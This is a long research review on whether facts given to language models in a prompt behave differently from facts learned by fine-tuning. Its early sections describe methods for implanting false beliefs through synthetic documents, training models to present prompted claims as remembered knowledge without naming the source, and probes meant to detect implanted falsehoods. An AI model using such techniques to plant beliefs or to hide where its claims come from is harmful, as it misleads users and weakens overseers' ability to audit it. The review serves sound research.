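- For prompting, another model wrote 20 prompts meant to make the claim as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- For direct editing, they changed particular weights so that a subject led to a new answer. For example, the usual temperature for baking a cake became 450°F instead of 350°F.
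- For synthetic document fine-tuning, another model wrote 40,000 documents that all took the claim to be true, such as news articles and textbook passages. The researchers then trained Llama on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers first tested whether the model used a claim in tasks only distantly related to it. For the claim about cakes, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Prompting and fine-tuning on synthetic documents both worked well, except on the most implausible claims in the practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed. A claim in the prompt can therefore influence reasoning several steps away from it, much as a trained claim can.

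The second measure was whether the model kept to the false claim when challenged, and here the two methods gave different results. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked it to find mistakes in a text that repeated the claim, or had another model argue against it for four turns. One false claim was that Kansas voters passed a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution. With this claim in its prompt, Llama at first repeated it, but when asked what was wrong with that answer, it correctly said that voters had defeated the amendment. The model trained on synthetic documents continued to say that the amendment had passed.

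More reasoning made little difference to trained claims. Slocum and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, which can write a long chain of thought, and told it to look for contradictions in what it knew. It changed its conclusion partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. They did not test chains longer than about 1,200 tokens, because the model started repeating itself.

The third measure used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to tell true statements from false ones. Standard probes classified most implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from the prompt or from synthetic documents. A stricter probe, trained on other implanted claims as well as ordinary facts, identified most of the false claims. It missed only the most plausible ones learned from synthetic documents, including all those about events after the model's original training data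 ended.

A probe can distinguish two kinds of statement for reasons unrelated to belief. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the stricter probe was detecting this difference. If so, it responded to the wording of the training text rather than to doubt about the claim.

### Plausibility and variety

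Synthetic documents implanted some claims better than others. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, Llama used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the prompt contained detailed accounts of both the true and the false version, neither prompting nor training made the model reliably choose the most implausible claims. A technical falsehood, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, was much easier to implant.

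The probability the original model assigned to a false claim explained about 60% of the variation on most of the measures. All the claims were trained into the weights in the same way, so the training method can't account for these differences. A model that abandons a claim when challenged may do so because the claim fits poorly with everything else the model has learned.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the variety of the training documents by keeping their number at 40,000 and changing how many different instructions they used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model about a claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in distantly related tasks, where paraphrases of a single account worked worst.

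This may help explain a different result in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026). Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false documents. When asked directly about the false facts, the models chose the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, however, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matched true documents. The difference between the two tests resembles the knowing–using gap that Dai and colleagues found.

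Models can also bring up trained claims when the question doesn't call for them. After training on synthetic documents alone, Llama sometimes mentioned an implanted claim about an ALS drug when asked generally how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this, which suggests that the cause was the narrow range of training texts and not simply the storage of a claim in the weights.

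### An uneven contest

The comparison between prompting and synthetic documents used very different amounts of data. The trained model was trained on about 20 million tokens supporting each claim, in documents of about 500 tokens each, while the prompted model was given a single prompt. Adding 20 example exchanges, eight of them about the claim, to a simpler prompt improved its results, but synthetic documents still did better.

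The prompted model also still had the real result of the Kansas vote in its weights, so it could return to that result when researchers asked it to reconsider. Training the other model on 40,000 documents had made the false result more probable and the real one less probable, leaving little of the real result to return to. The test therefore partly measures how much of the original fact each method left available.

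Stronger evidence did weaken trained claims. When Slocum and colleagues simulated a web search that returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained model asserted the false claim much less often. When the search instead returned the false account to the original model, that model moved towards the false claim to a similar extent on most kinds of claim. The same text had less effect as a system prompt (general instructions placed before a conversation) than as a search result, so how firmly a model holds a prompted claim depends on how the prompt presents it.

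### Training a model to accept claims in its prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested whether training could remove the difference between facts given in a prompt and facts learned by fine-tuning. They trained a single Qwen3-8B model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew, then tested it on claims it had never seen in training.

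Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the claim without naming the prompt as its source. An answer fails if it includes a remark such as "the provided facts say", even if only in the chain of thought. In one test, the original Qwen acted on the false claim in 30% of its answers, but only 8% did so without naming the source.

On simple questions about unseen claims, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, a gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase beyond 100 facts. In an appendix, the figures for answers that never cite the prompt are about 54% after 100 facts and 76% after 4,000, so the higher figures may include some answers that cite it.

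In one example, the marked part of the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, and the user asked how old Apple was. The trained model wrote in its chain of thought that it remembered this, assumed the year was 2023, and answered 28. The model had just read this claim in the prompt, so a model's statement that it remembers something does not show that the information came from its weights.

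Sutradhar and Roger also fine-tuned 25 separate models, each on 10,000 synthetic documents about one claim, and compared them with the single model. The results depended on the kind of question:

- When asked what would follow from a claim, or to make an estimate that depended on it, the single model did nearly as well as the separate models on most kinds of claim.
- In practical tasks, such as correcting code, it named the prompt as its source much more often.
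- On claims about events after Qwen's original training data ended, it did worse than the separate models in every test.

Sutradhar and Roger suggest that Qwen attributed the claims in the last result to the prompt because nothing it knew about these events could contradict them. A model might therefore name its source because it has no other knowledge of a subject, and not because it doubts or rejects the claim.

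The form of the claim also mattered. Rewriting the claims as news articles or policy documents reduced the share of answers that acted on the claim without citing it from 77% to about 40%. These documents were also in the marked part of the prompt, so the claims reached the model in the same way.

In another variant, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the prompt. The model then mentioned the prompt less often and matched the separate models on some tests. But Sutradhar and Roger point out that they trained this variant on the same measure they used to evaluate it. It may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without relying on the claims any more than before.

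The original training also worked less well on a larger model. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of the unseen claims, but it followed at most 20% of them without citing the prompt. More than three quarters of the answers that followed a claim still cited the prompt instead of presenting the claim as the model's own knowledge.

The claims in the main tests also came from the same generator as the training facts. On 50 claims from two public datasets, the 8B model's belief rate was lower, but it too rose with the number of training facts, from about 16% to about 60%.

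### Push-back and internal signs of doubt

When the user pushed back, models still gave up claims in the prompt more easily than claims learned by fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger asked about a claim, said that reliable sources contradicted it, and then told the model to correct itself. In a run with 80 claims, the original Qwen still asserted the false claim at the end of 0.6% of conversations. Training raised this to 47%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 55%. In the main comparison, the separately fine-tuned models asserted the false claim even more often.

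Some of the gap may have existed before the first challenge. A conversation counted as a success only if the model asserted the claim in its first answer and after both challenges, so the score does not distinguish failing to accept a claim from failing to defend it.

Sutradhar and Roger then looked for signs that the model internally treated the claims as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates an internal state into the words it makes more likely. At several layers, they counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after the original Qwen read a claim, the average count was 0.534 for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. After training, it was 0.013 for false claims and 0.010 for true ones, so the signs that the model treated the claims as false had almost disappeared.

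Training also made the model less sensitive to false statements outside the marked part of the prompt, which is some reason for caution. For these statements, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The count predicted which claims the model would defend only in the variant trained with reinforcement learning, which more often gave up claims with a higher count.

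The lens and the standard probes also gave different results for ordinary prompting. The lens showed that the original Qwen treated false claims in its prompt differently from true ones, whereas Slocum and colleagues' standard probes mostly classed prompted claims as true. The models and prompts also differed, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the methods. Neither result shows a fixed internal difference between claims from the prompt and claims from training.

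### When the training text says that a claim is false

Models handle a warning differently when it is in the prompt than when it is in the training data. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document, saying that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. When they asked Llama whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily recognised the warning. But training on these documents implanted all but the most implausible claims about as well as training on documents without the warning. A longer notice that identified the false parts of each document was no better at preventing the model from learning the plausible claims.

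In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found much the same with Qwen3-8B. Some training documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and others described people and things that did not exist. The table shows how often the model later rejected the claims.

| Claims | Documents without warnings | Documents with warnings before and after the text |
|---|---|---|
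| Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory | 22% | 22% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% |
| 50 invented subjects from different fields | 7% | 12% |

The warnings helped little or not at all, even for the outlandish claim about Sheeran. The warning seemed to backfire for the dentist, but the score without warnings varied widely with the order of the documents.

Penman suggests that warnings fail because they are only a small part of the text. The rest of each document repeats the claim that Sheeran won, so the model can lower its loss by assigning the victory a higher probability, without learning to apply the warning to a later question. A warning in a prompt is still in the context when the model answers.

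The kind of warning may affect how much a model believes a false document. In an informal LessWrong post, gabeorosan reports that simply stating that a document was false had little effect, but that models believed its claims less when the training text attributed the document to a known fiction author or quoted an expert who denied the claims. The post suggests that models learn more from framings that resemble ordinary text, but it is weak evidence compared with the two larger studies.

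A label telling the model to pretend worked much better. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on conversations in which the system prompt said a set of claims was false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed this instruction for testing, the model no longer asserted the claims. They suggest that the model had learned the claims as part of a role. The same instruction above ordinary documents reduced belief but did not prevent it, so the conversational format seems to have helped.

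### Are these differences learned habits?

A model can also name a source for a claim it learned in training. Penman altered the updates to the weights, rather than adding warnings to the text, so that the model would treat the claims as fictional. The model then rejected them in 76% to 94% of its answers. Another version taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the claims as a test. When asked about the invented dentist, the model named this source in 79% of the answers that rejected the claim.

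Neither the prompt nor the training documents mentioned Redwood Research. The model learned the attribution from the altered updates and did not trace the claim to a particular document. Together with Qwen3-8B's claims to remember what it had just read, this shows that naming a source is a learned behavior, which developers can train for facts from either the prompt or fine-tuning. Ordinary models may still cite their prompts more often than their training, but the citation alone cannot identify where a fact came from.

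It is harder to fully explain why models give up prompted claims when challenged. Training made Qwen3-8B defend claims in its prompt much more often, so part of this behaviour is learned too. Models also give up claims in their weights when the contrary evidence looks authoritative enough. But Qwen3-8B still held prompted claims less firmly than separately fine-tuned models held trained ones, even for recent events, about which it had no conflicting information in its weights. The fine-tuned models had trained on 10,000 documents about each claim, while Qwen3-8B had only the claim in its prompt. The prompt itself may make a claim easier to give up, but the large difference in supporting text could also explain the gap.

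## Do the differences come from where a fact is stored or from how it was learned?

A fact in a prompt differs from a fact learned by fine-tuning in both where it is stored and how it was learned. When a model reads a prompt, it computes keys and values that hold the fact. Fine-tuning instead stores the fact in the weights through gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments to lower a loss. Most comparisons change both the storage location and the learning method, so they can't show which one makes a fine-tuned fact hard to reverse or combine with other facts.

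Some newer methods change only one of them:

| Where the fact is | Put there by reading | Put there by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | Ordinary prompt | Trained cache |
| Weights | Weight update written by a second network | Ordinary fine-tuning, prompt distillation |

If a behaviour depends on where the fact is stored, a trained cache should act like a prompt. If it depends on how the fact was learned, a trained cache should act like fine-tuned weights, and its behaviour should change when the training changes.

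### Training a cache

The stored keys and values of a text are its key-value cache. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained such caches directly. They froze the model's weights and used gradient descent to adjust the keys and values of a small number of tokens. The model attends to the trained cache as if it were the start of the prompt, although its vectors no longer stand for particular words. A trained cache is typically 10 to 100 times smaller than the ordinary cache of the same text, according to a follow-up, *Cartridges at Scale* (2026).

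In one version, they trained the cache to predict the next token of a company's financial filing, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The cache memorised the text almost perfectly, using 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache. But the model did poorly on questions that required more than repeating the text.

In the other version, a model with part of the document in its prompt wrote questions and answers about it. Training then pushed the model with the cache to give the same next-token probabilities as the model with the text in its prompt. These caches matched ordinary prompting on many kinds of question.

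The model read both caches by attention, yet with the first cache it showed the narrow recall usually associated with fine-tuning. Attention to stored keys and values is therefore not enough for a model to use information flexibly.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also kept the training the same and changed where the information was stored. They trained a cache and LoRA (a small set of added weights) on a textbook about Kalamang, a language with little written text, then compared them on translation from Kalamang. At about 0.6 GB each, the cache scored 4.5 points higher than LoRA on chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

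Changes to the training made larger differences on the same task. Generating the questions with several kinds of instruction instead of one added 7.9 points. Training the model to match the prompted model's probabilities, instead of to predict the next token of the same conversations, added 8.6 points. These figures come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

One difference did depend on where the information was stored. As the LoRA weights grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With key-value caches of similar sizes, it fell only from 54.7% to 54.3%. Adding keys and values seems to disturb unrelated knowledge less than changing weights does.

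A trained cache is an imperfect test because its training starts from the real keys and values of the document's first tokens. On questions about medical records, accuracy was 55.3% with this starting point and 29.9% with random vectors. Starting from the keys and values of random tokens gave 51.3%, so most of the benefit came from starting with vectors the model could already use. The main tests also did not test whether the model could reverse isolated facts. Researchers have only begun to study the internal structure of trained caches, and *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) calls its investigation preliminary.

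### Distilling a prompt into weights

The same kind of training can put facts into weights. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, call this prompt distillation. It has three steps:

1. A model writes questions about a document and answers them with the document in its prompt.
2. The same model, acting as the teacher, reads the document, the question and the answer, and gives a probability for every possible token at each position in the answer.
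3. A copy with added LoRA weights, the student, learns to give the same probabilities without the document.

At each position, the loss is

Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / p′(v)),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p′(v) is the student's. Suppose the teacher has read about Drevonia and begins its answer with "Kalmet" 90% of the time and "The" 10% of the time, as in "The capital is Kalmet". The student's loss is zero when it gives the same probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answer "Kalmet" would push that probability towards 100%, penalising a harmless difference in wording. Where the document makes no difference to the next word, the teacher and student already agree, so distillation has little to change.

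The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over four sets of 1,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, news stories, Reddit posts and product reviews.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No new facts | 35.6% |
| Next-token training on the documents | 46.5% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80.7% |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4% |
| Retrieval, with documents in the prompt | 89.2% |

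The three trained models all hold the facts in their weights, but their scores range from 46.5% to 88.4%. Prompt distillation and ordinary fine-tuning used the same training questions, so most of the difference between them probably comes from learning the teacher's probabilities instead of fixed answers. The low score for training on the documents is harder to interpret, because that training included no question answering, while the other two models had 30 training questions for every test question, all generated from the same documents.

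Prompt distillation teaches the student to behave like a prompted model only on the training questions and others like them. The student can learn the reverse direction from a question such as "Which country has Kalmet as its capital?", because the teacher can answer it from its prompt. Without such questions, the loss contains no signal for the reverse. Distillation therefore shows that weights can support much of a prompted model's behaviour, but not that they would acquire it from the document alone. *MixSD* (2026) also has the model produce its own training targets, partly with the correct answer in its prompt.

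### Documents as small weight updates

Parametric RAG searches for documents as ordinary retrieval does, but adds their content to the model's weights instead of the prompt. In the standard version, a developer trains a small LoRA update for each document in advance. When a question arrives, the system finds the relevant documents and adds their updates to the weights.

In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Wu, Han and colleagues (2025) compared this with ordinary retrieval and with a combination of the two. They used four existing question sets, for which a search system chose Wikipedia passages, and 600 new questions about 2025 news, for which they supplied the correct passages.

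| Model and questions | No documents | Text in prompt | Weight updates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, existing questions | 22.0% | 28.0% | 25.6% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, existing questions | 17.9% | 24.1% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, existing questions | 27.9% | 31.3% | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 2025 news | 8.5% | 64.2% | 13.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2025 news | 7.2% | 64.0% | 9.2% | 70.3% |
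| Qwen2.5 7B, 2025 news | 15.8% | 69.8% | 20.3% | 77.2% |

On the news questions, the model scored about 50 points higher with the text in its prompt than with the weight updates, and a failed search can't be the reason. This gap doesn't show that weights are a poor place for new facts, because the updates involved very little training. Tang and colleagues trained each update for one pass on one rewritten version of the passage and three questions with answers. Kujanpää and colleagues trained Llama for about ten passes on far more questions, with LoRA weights of rank 1,024 instead of 2 (a higher rank means more added weights).

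Lack of space is an unlikely cause, because even the small update for Qwen2.5 1.5B contains about 1.76 million numbers for a single passage. The format of the training text may have mattered more. Each example contained the document, then a question, then the answer, so the model could predict the answer by reading the document. The loss on the answer would then be low, and training would do little to store the fact in the weights.

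Combining the text with the weight updates worked best. Tang and colleagues suggest that the updates give the model general guidance about a document, while the text supplies the details. The updates also teach the model how to answer this kind of question, so to control for that, the researchers trained one generic update on examples from many documents. On one set of multi-hop questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 47.3% with the text and the generic update, compared with 40.0% with the text and the document's own updates. In the other five comparisons, the document's own updates did better by 1 to 10 points, so practice at answering questions explains only some of the benefit.

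When the passages contained false facts, models gave the false answers more often with the weight updates than without any documents, more often still with the text in the prompt, and most often with both.

A variant called DyP-RAG fills the remaining place in the first table. It uses a second network to generate a weight update from a document, with no gradient descent on that document. On the news questions, the two models tested scored 9.2% and 6.0%, about the same as with no documents. The updates for unrelated passages were also almost identical, so the network had probably learned to produce a generic update. These results therefore don't show how a fact would behave if a network succeeded in writing it into the weights.

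### Is reading a prompt a temporary weight update?

Some researchers have proposed that in-context learning works like a brief round of training inside the model. The idea is easiest to see in linear attention, a simplified form in which the match between a query q and a key kᵢ is just their product. The output is then

Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = ΔW q,

where ΔW is a table of numbers computed from the prompt. If the layer would otherwise compute Wq, it now computes (W + ΔW)q, as if the prompt had changed its weights. A step of gradient descent on a simple layer has a similar form. For an input k and an error e, it adds a small multiple of ekᵀ to W.

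The theory relies on strong assumptions. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) point out that the accounts by von Oswald et al. (2023) and Akyürek et al. (2023) describe simplified models of linear regression. Attention in real language models is not linear. Chlon and Huang say that the effect of a real cache can still be written exactly as a weight update, but with step sizes that depend on the query. Each query then has its own update, whereas fine-tuning produces one update for all later questions.

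The theory also doesn't show that reading a fact in a prompt produces the same weight update as fine-tuning on it. Even if both count as weight updates, they may support different answers. As the reversal curse shows, a model can often reverse a fact in its prompt but not the same fact learned through next-token training.

Chlon and Huang offer a more general way to compare the two. They measure how many bits a memory saves when a model has to predict an answer, whether the memory is a cache or a set of weights. On average,

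bits saved = bits stored about the answer + correction of the model's initial guesses − decoding loss.

The decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one its memory would allow. Suppose there are eight equally likely countries, so identifying the right one takes three bits, and the initial guesses need no correction. If the memory contains the full fact but the model gives the right country a probability of only 50%, the model saves two bits and loses one in decoding. If a model saves nothing on a reversed question, the fact may be missing in that direction or stored in a form the model can't use.

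The same equation covers prompts and weights because it holds for any memory, so it can't show that the two work alike and differ only in degree.

### Rules and examples

Earlier work seemed to find a sharper contrast. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave small transformers objects with two features. Suppose red circles and red squares belong to group 1, and blue squares belong to group 2. A model that has learned that colour decides the group will put a blue circle in group 2. A model that compares whole examples will be undecided, because the blue circle matches the red circles in shape and the blue squares in colour.

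The models always followed the rule when they learned the groups in training, but split their answers equally between the two groups when they saw the examples in the prompt. This difference depended on the models' earlier training. After training on sequences that required rules, the models followed rules from the prompt as well. A pretrained language model with 70 billion weights also partly followed rules from its prompt, while one with 1 billion mostly compared examples. Chan and colleagues did not test how the pretrained models generalised from their weights.

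Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a more closely matched comparison in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. Llama 3 8B had to sort pairs of numbers into two groups separated by a straight line. It received the same examples in the same order, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, and reached similar accuracy both ways.

The remaining mistakes differed. With the examples in its prompt, Llama's answers were more biased toward a rule about which number was larger, a comparison it had probably learned in pretraining. If the examples strictly alternated between groups, it put every new pair in the same group, whatever the numbers were. Prompting also left more information about the individual numbers in its internal states, whereas fine-tuning made the states within each group nearly alike. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't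 mean the model reached its answers in the same way. But the task didn't require recalling facts, and using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning reduced the difference in internal states.

### Bringing a document back into the prompt

In psychology, latent learning means learning something that is useless now but may be useful later. In a classic experiment, rats that were not hungry explored a maze containing food. Later, when they were hungry, they went straight to the food. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that language models learn what helps with their training task, but often don't learn what they would need to use the same information in other ways.

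Researchers tested this with invented codes. Some training documents listed a code's symbols and their replacements, while others used the code to encode messages. Some symbols appeared in a code's list but never in its messages. A transformer trained from scratch could recite the list, and could encode these symbols when the list was in its prompt. But it scored close to zero when it had to encode them from memory.

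Lampinen and colleagues then trained another model with relevant earlier documents in its prompt, mixed with irrelevant ones, and tested it in the same way. This model could encode most of the missing symbols, and it did well on reversed facts in a similar experiment. Bringing a document back into the prompt therefore let the model use the information in ways that training alone had not.

However, the model had the document in its prompt, so this doesn't show that it could retrieve more from its weights. The researchers also made sure that the prompt always included the right document.

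Even when the model had the right document, it had to learn how to use it. Some training documents stated a relation in both directions, which let the model practise reversing facts within a document. Without these documents in training, accuracy on unseen reversals was only about 12%, even with retrieval. In mazes based on the rat experiments, retrieval helped models reach new goals, but the models still often failed.

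### In kind or by degree?

The best argument for a difference in kind is that training finishes before anyone asks the question, while a model with the document in its prompt can use the question to find the facts it needs. Developers can train for the questions they expect, but they can't list everything a user might ask about a document. On this view, prompt distillation is not a counterexample, because the student learns answers that a model first had to produce with the document in its prompt.

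Facts given in a prompt and facts learned by fine-tuning may differ only in degree, because changes in training can reduce or remove many of the supposed differences. Masked training lets models reverse facts stored in weights, and other training can make a model treat claims in its prompt as things it already knows. Trained caches can show narrow recall even though the model reads them by attention, as it reads a prompt. The difference in timing is also less sharp than it seems, because a fine-tuned model can write down a remembered fact when it sees the question and then reason from it.

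The evidence suggests that models' answers depend more on how a fact was learned than on where it is stored. Whether a fact arrives in training or in the prompt explains why prompting needs so much less preparation, but it doesn't predict a fixed pattern of errors. A fine-tuned model does better when its training covered the kind of question it is asked. There is still some evidence that storage itself matters. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that putting the same material into a model's weights damaged its general knowledge more than storing it outside them.

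### What a double dissociation would need

Researchers who study human memory have long faced a similar problem. One of their main tools is the double dissociation, in which one condition impairs task A but not task B, and another does the reverse. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could repeat a short list of digits but could hardly form lasting memories of new events. Around 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a patient who could repeat only one or two digits but had normal long-term learning. Many psychologists took such cases as evidence for separate short-term and long-term memory systems.

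A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because the impaired task may just be harder. Finding the opposite pattern as well makes this unlikely, but critics have raised other objections:

- One change can help one task and hurt another within a single system. For example, more training may improve a language model's recall while making it worse at reading passages.
- Damage to different parts of one network can produce opposite patterns. David Plaut demonstrated this in 1995 with an artificial network for reading, in which one kind of damage mainly affected abstract words and another mainly affected concrete ones.
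- If researchers examine enough patients and tasks, some opposite patterns will occur by chance, and striking cases are more likely to be published.

Deleting a sentence from a language model's prompt can remove one fact, and undoing fine-tuning can remove another, but this shows only that the facts were stored in different places, which nobody disputes. Evidence for two kinds of knowledge would have to show that models answer one kind of question better when the facts are in the prompt and another kind better when the facts are in the weights, even when they recall the facts equally well from both. This pattern would also have to hold when the training changes.

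A researcher could test this by teaching a model the same invented facts in four ways. Each version would store the facts in either a trained cache or LoRA weights, and learn them by either next-token prediction or distillation from a prompt. Once all four versions answered direct questions equally well, the researcher could test how well they reverse single facts and draw inferences from clues spread over many documents. If both caches did better on reversals and both sets of weights did better on the scattered clues, storage would be the likely cause. If both distilled versions could reverse facts and both next-token versions could not, the cause would be the training. Eyuboglu and colleagues have already built at least three of the four versions for other tasks.

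## Can a test show which source produced a particular answer?

Comparing trained caches with LoRA weights would show average differences over many questions, but not which source produced a particular answer. Suppose a company's chatbot has a document about France in its prompt and answers that the capital is Paris. The answer could have come from the document or from what the model learned in training. The obvious way to check is to delete the document and ask again.

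### Asking again without the passage

Models often choose their words partly at random, so a single repeat can mislead. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, allow for this by asking a question once with some information in the prompt and then four times without it. If the original answer agrees with the information, they count how many of the four repeats give the same answer. They classify the information as influential if the count is zero or one and non-influential if it is three or four, and they leave a count of two unscored. If the original answer disagrees with the information, they classify the information as non-influential.

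The test works best when the model would almost always or almost never give the answer unaided. If the model has an even chance of giving it unaided, the test will count the information as influential 31% of the time and as non-influential 31% of the time, and will leave the other 38% of cases unscored.

If a fact is invented, an experimenter can run a second test by giving the passage to a copy of the model that was never trained on that fact. The table shows the expected results of both tests in four cases, assuming the model reads and recalls perfectly.

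| Where the facts are | Example | Answer without the passage | Answer from the untrained copy, with the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The passage names Kalmet as the capital of Drevonia | Lost | Kept |
| Weights only | The model trained on the capital, and the passage is about something else | Kept | Lost |
| Both, in agreement | The model trained on the capital, and the passage also names it | Kept | Kept |
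| One fact in each | The passage says that parliament sits in the capital, and only the weights hold the capital's name | Lost | Lost |

Deleting the passage gives a clear result in the first two cases. But it gives the same result when both sources contain the fact as when only the weights do. It also can't distinguish an answer read from the passage from one inferred by combining the passage with a remembered fact. A reader can often tell these last two apart by checking the passage. If "Kalmet" isn't there, it must have come from somewhere else.

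It is harder to tell which source produced an answer when the prompt and the training agree. The second test shows that the passage would have been enough without the training, but not which source the model used. The test also can't be run for most real facts, because it requires a copy of the model that wasn't trained on the fact. For example, nobody has a copy of a commercial model that wasn't trained on text naming the capital of France.

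*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces this difficulty to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of causation. In the theory's simplest form, an effect depends on a cause if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. When two causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect, the effect depends on neither, so experiments that remove one cause at a time miss both. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit and say their test measures dependence, not what the model relied on internally.

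Changing the document doesn't solve the problem either. If the document now names Lyon and the model answers "Lyon", this shows it can follow the document over its memory. But the change has created a knowledge conflict, and the model may behave differently when its sources conflict than when they agree.

### Tools that score each passage

Software for tracing answers to documents often uses the same principle. It removes parts of the prompt, measures how much less probable the answer becomes, and uses the results to score each part. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested four such methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models on one collection of cybersecurity texts, then put six passages in the prompt for each question, three from that collection and three from another.

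After fine-tuning, the methods ranked the passages differently than they had for the original model. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order. Scores generally fell for the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant, or that it is relevant but the model has already learned its content.

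Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to label each passage by whether its content was in the fine-tuning data. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This isn't surprising, because they used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. Since the model needed none of the six passages, removing them offered little basis for telling them apart. The labels also record only which collection a passage came from, not whether the model used its memory of it.

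### Asking the model what it used

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model's report of what it relied on could replace the removal test. They gave 11 leading models questions that included a suggested answer from the user, and instructed them to end by naming any information they had relied on. When a suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models named it 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 named it 55% of the time, but also named 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. If half of all suggestions change the answer, GPT-5.5's report is correct 71% of the time when it names the suggestion and 63% of the time when it doesn't.

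Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own answers, correcting only the final statement to match the result of the removal test. The average of Qwen3-8B's accuracies on influential and non-influential suggestions rose from 49% to 86%. However, the model learned the removal test's definition of influence, so when it reports relying on nothing, this means at best that it would have given the same answer without the information. It may still have read and used that information.

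### Reading the model's activations

A researcher who can inspect a model while it answers may be able to identify the answer's source without removing anything. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to predict the source from the model's activations (its internal vectors). The prompts contradicted what the model had learned. For example, one stated that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Japan and then asked for his citizenship. The researchers labelled the answer as coming from the prompt if it was "Japan" and from the weights if it was the model's original answer, and discarded any other answer.

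Each classifier was tested on kinds of fact it had not trained on. For Pythia-1.4B, accuracy reached 87% when the classifier used the vector at the words for the relation, such as "is a citizen of". Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was about 50% at the first word of the prompt, as expected, because the model had not yet read the false statement. Results varied somewhat with the random sample of examples, with a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 11 percentage points.

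When the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, though, the answer itself shows which source the model used. A classifier would be more useful when the two sources agree, but Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. Their classifiers may have learned to predict which source the model will use in a conflict, which may not be the same as recognising where an answer came from.

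Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts in their training data. They used three kinds of prompt to check whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. They deleted the name from the passage if the model could recall it, so that the model had to use its memory, and otherwise left the name in, so that the model had to read it.

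Simple classifiers trained on these examples scored 0.91 to 0.96 out of 1 on new examples. They also identified the source correctly 92% to over 99% of the time on two existing question sets, one with passages and one without. Although they weren't trained on conflict prompts, they did better on them than Tighidet's own classifiers in all three models.

This design also has a weakness, because every answer from the weights was about a fact the model had learned, and every answer from the prompt was about one it hadn't. A classifier could therefore succeed by detecting whether the model had learned the fact, or whether the name was in the prompt. Classifiers given only the wording of the passages, without the model's activations, already scored about 0.65 to 0.68.

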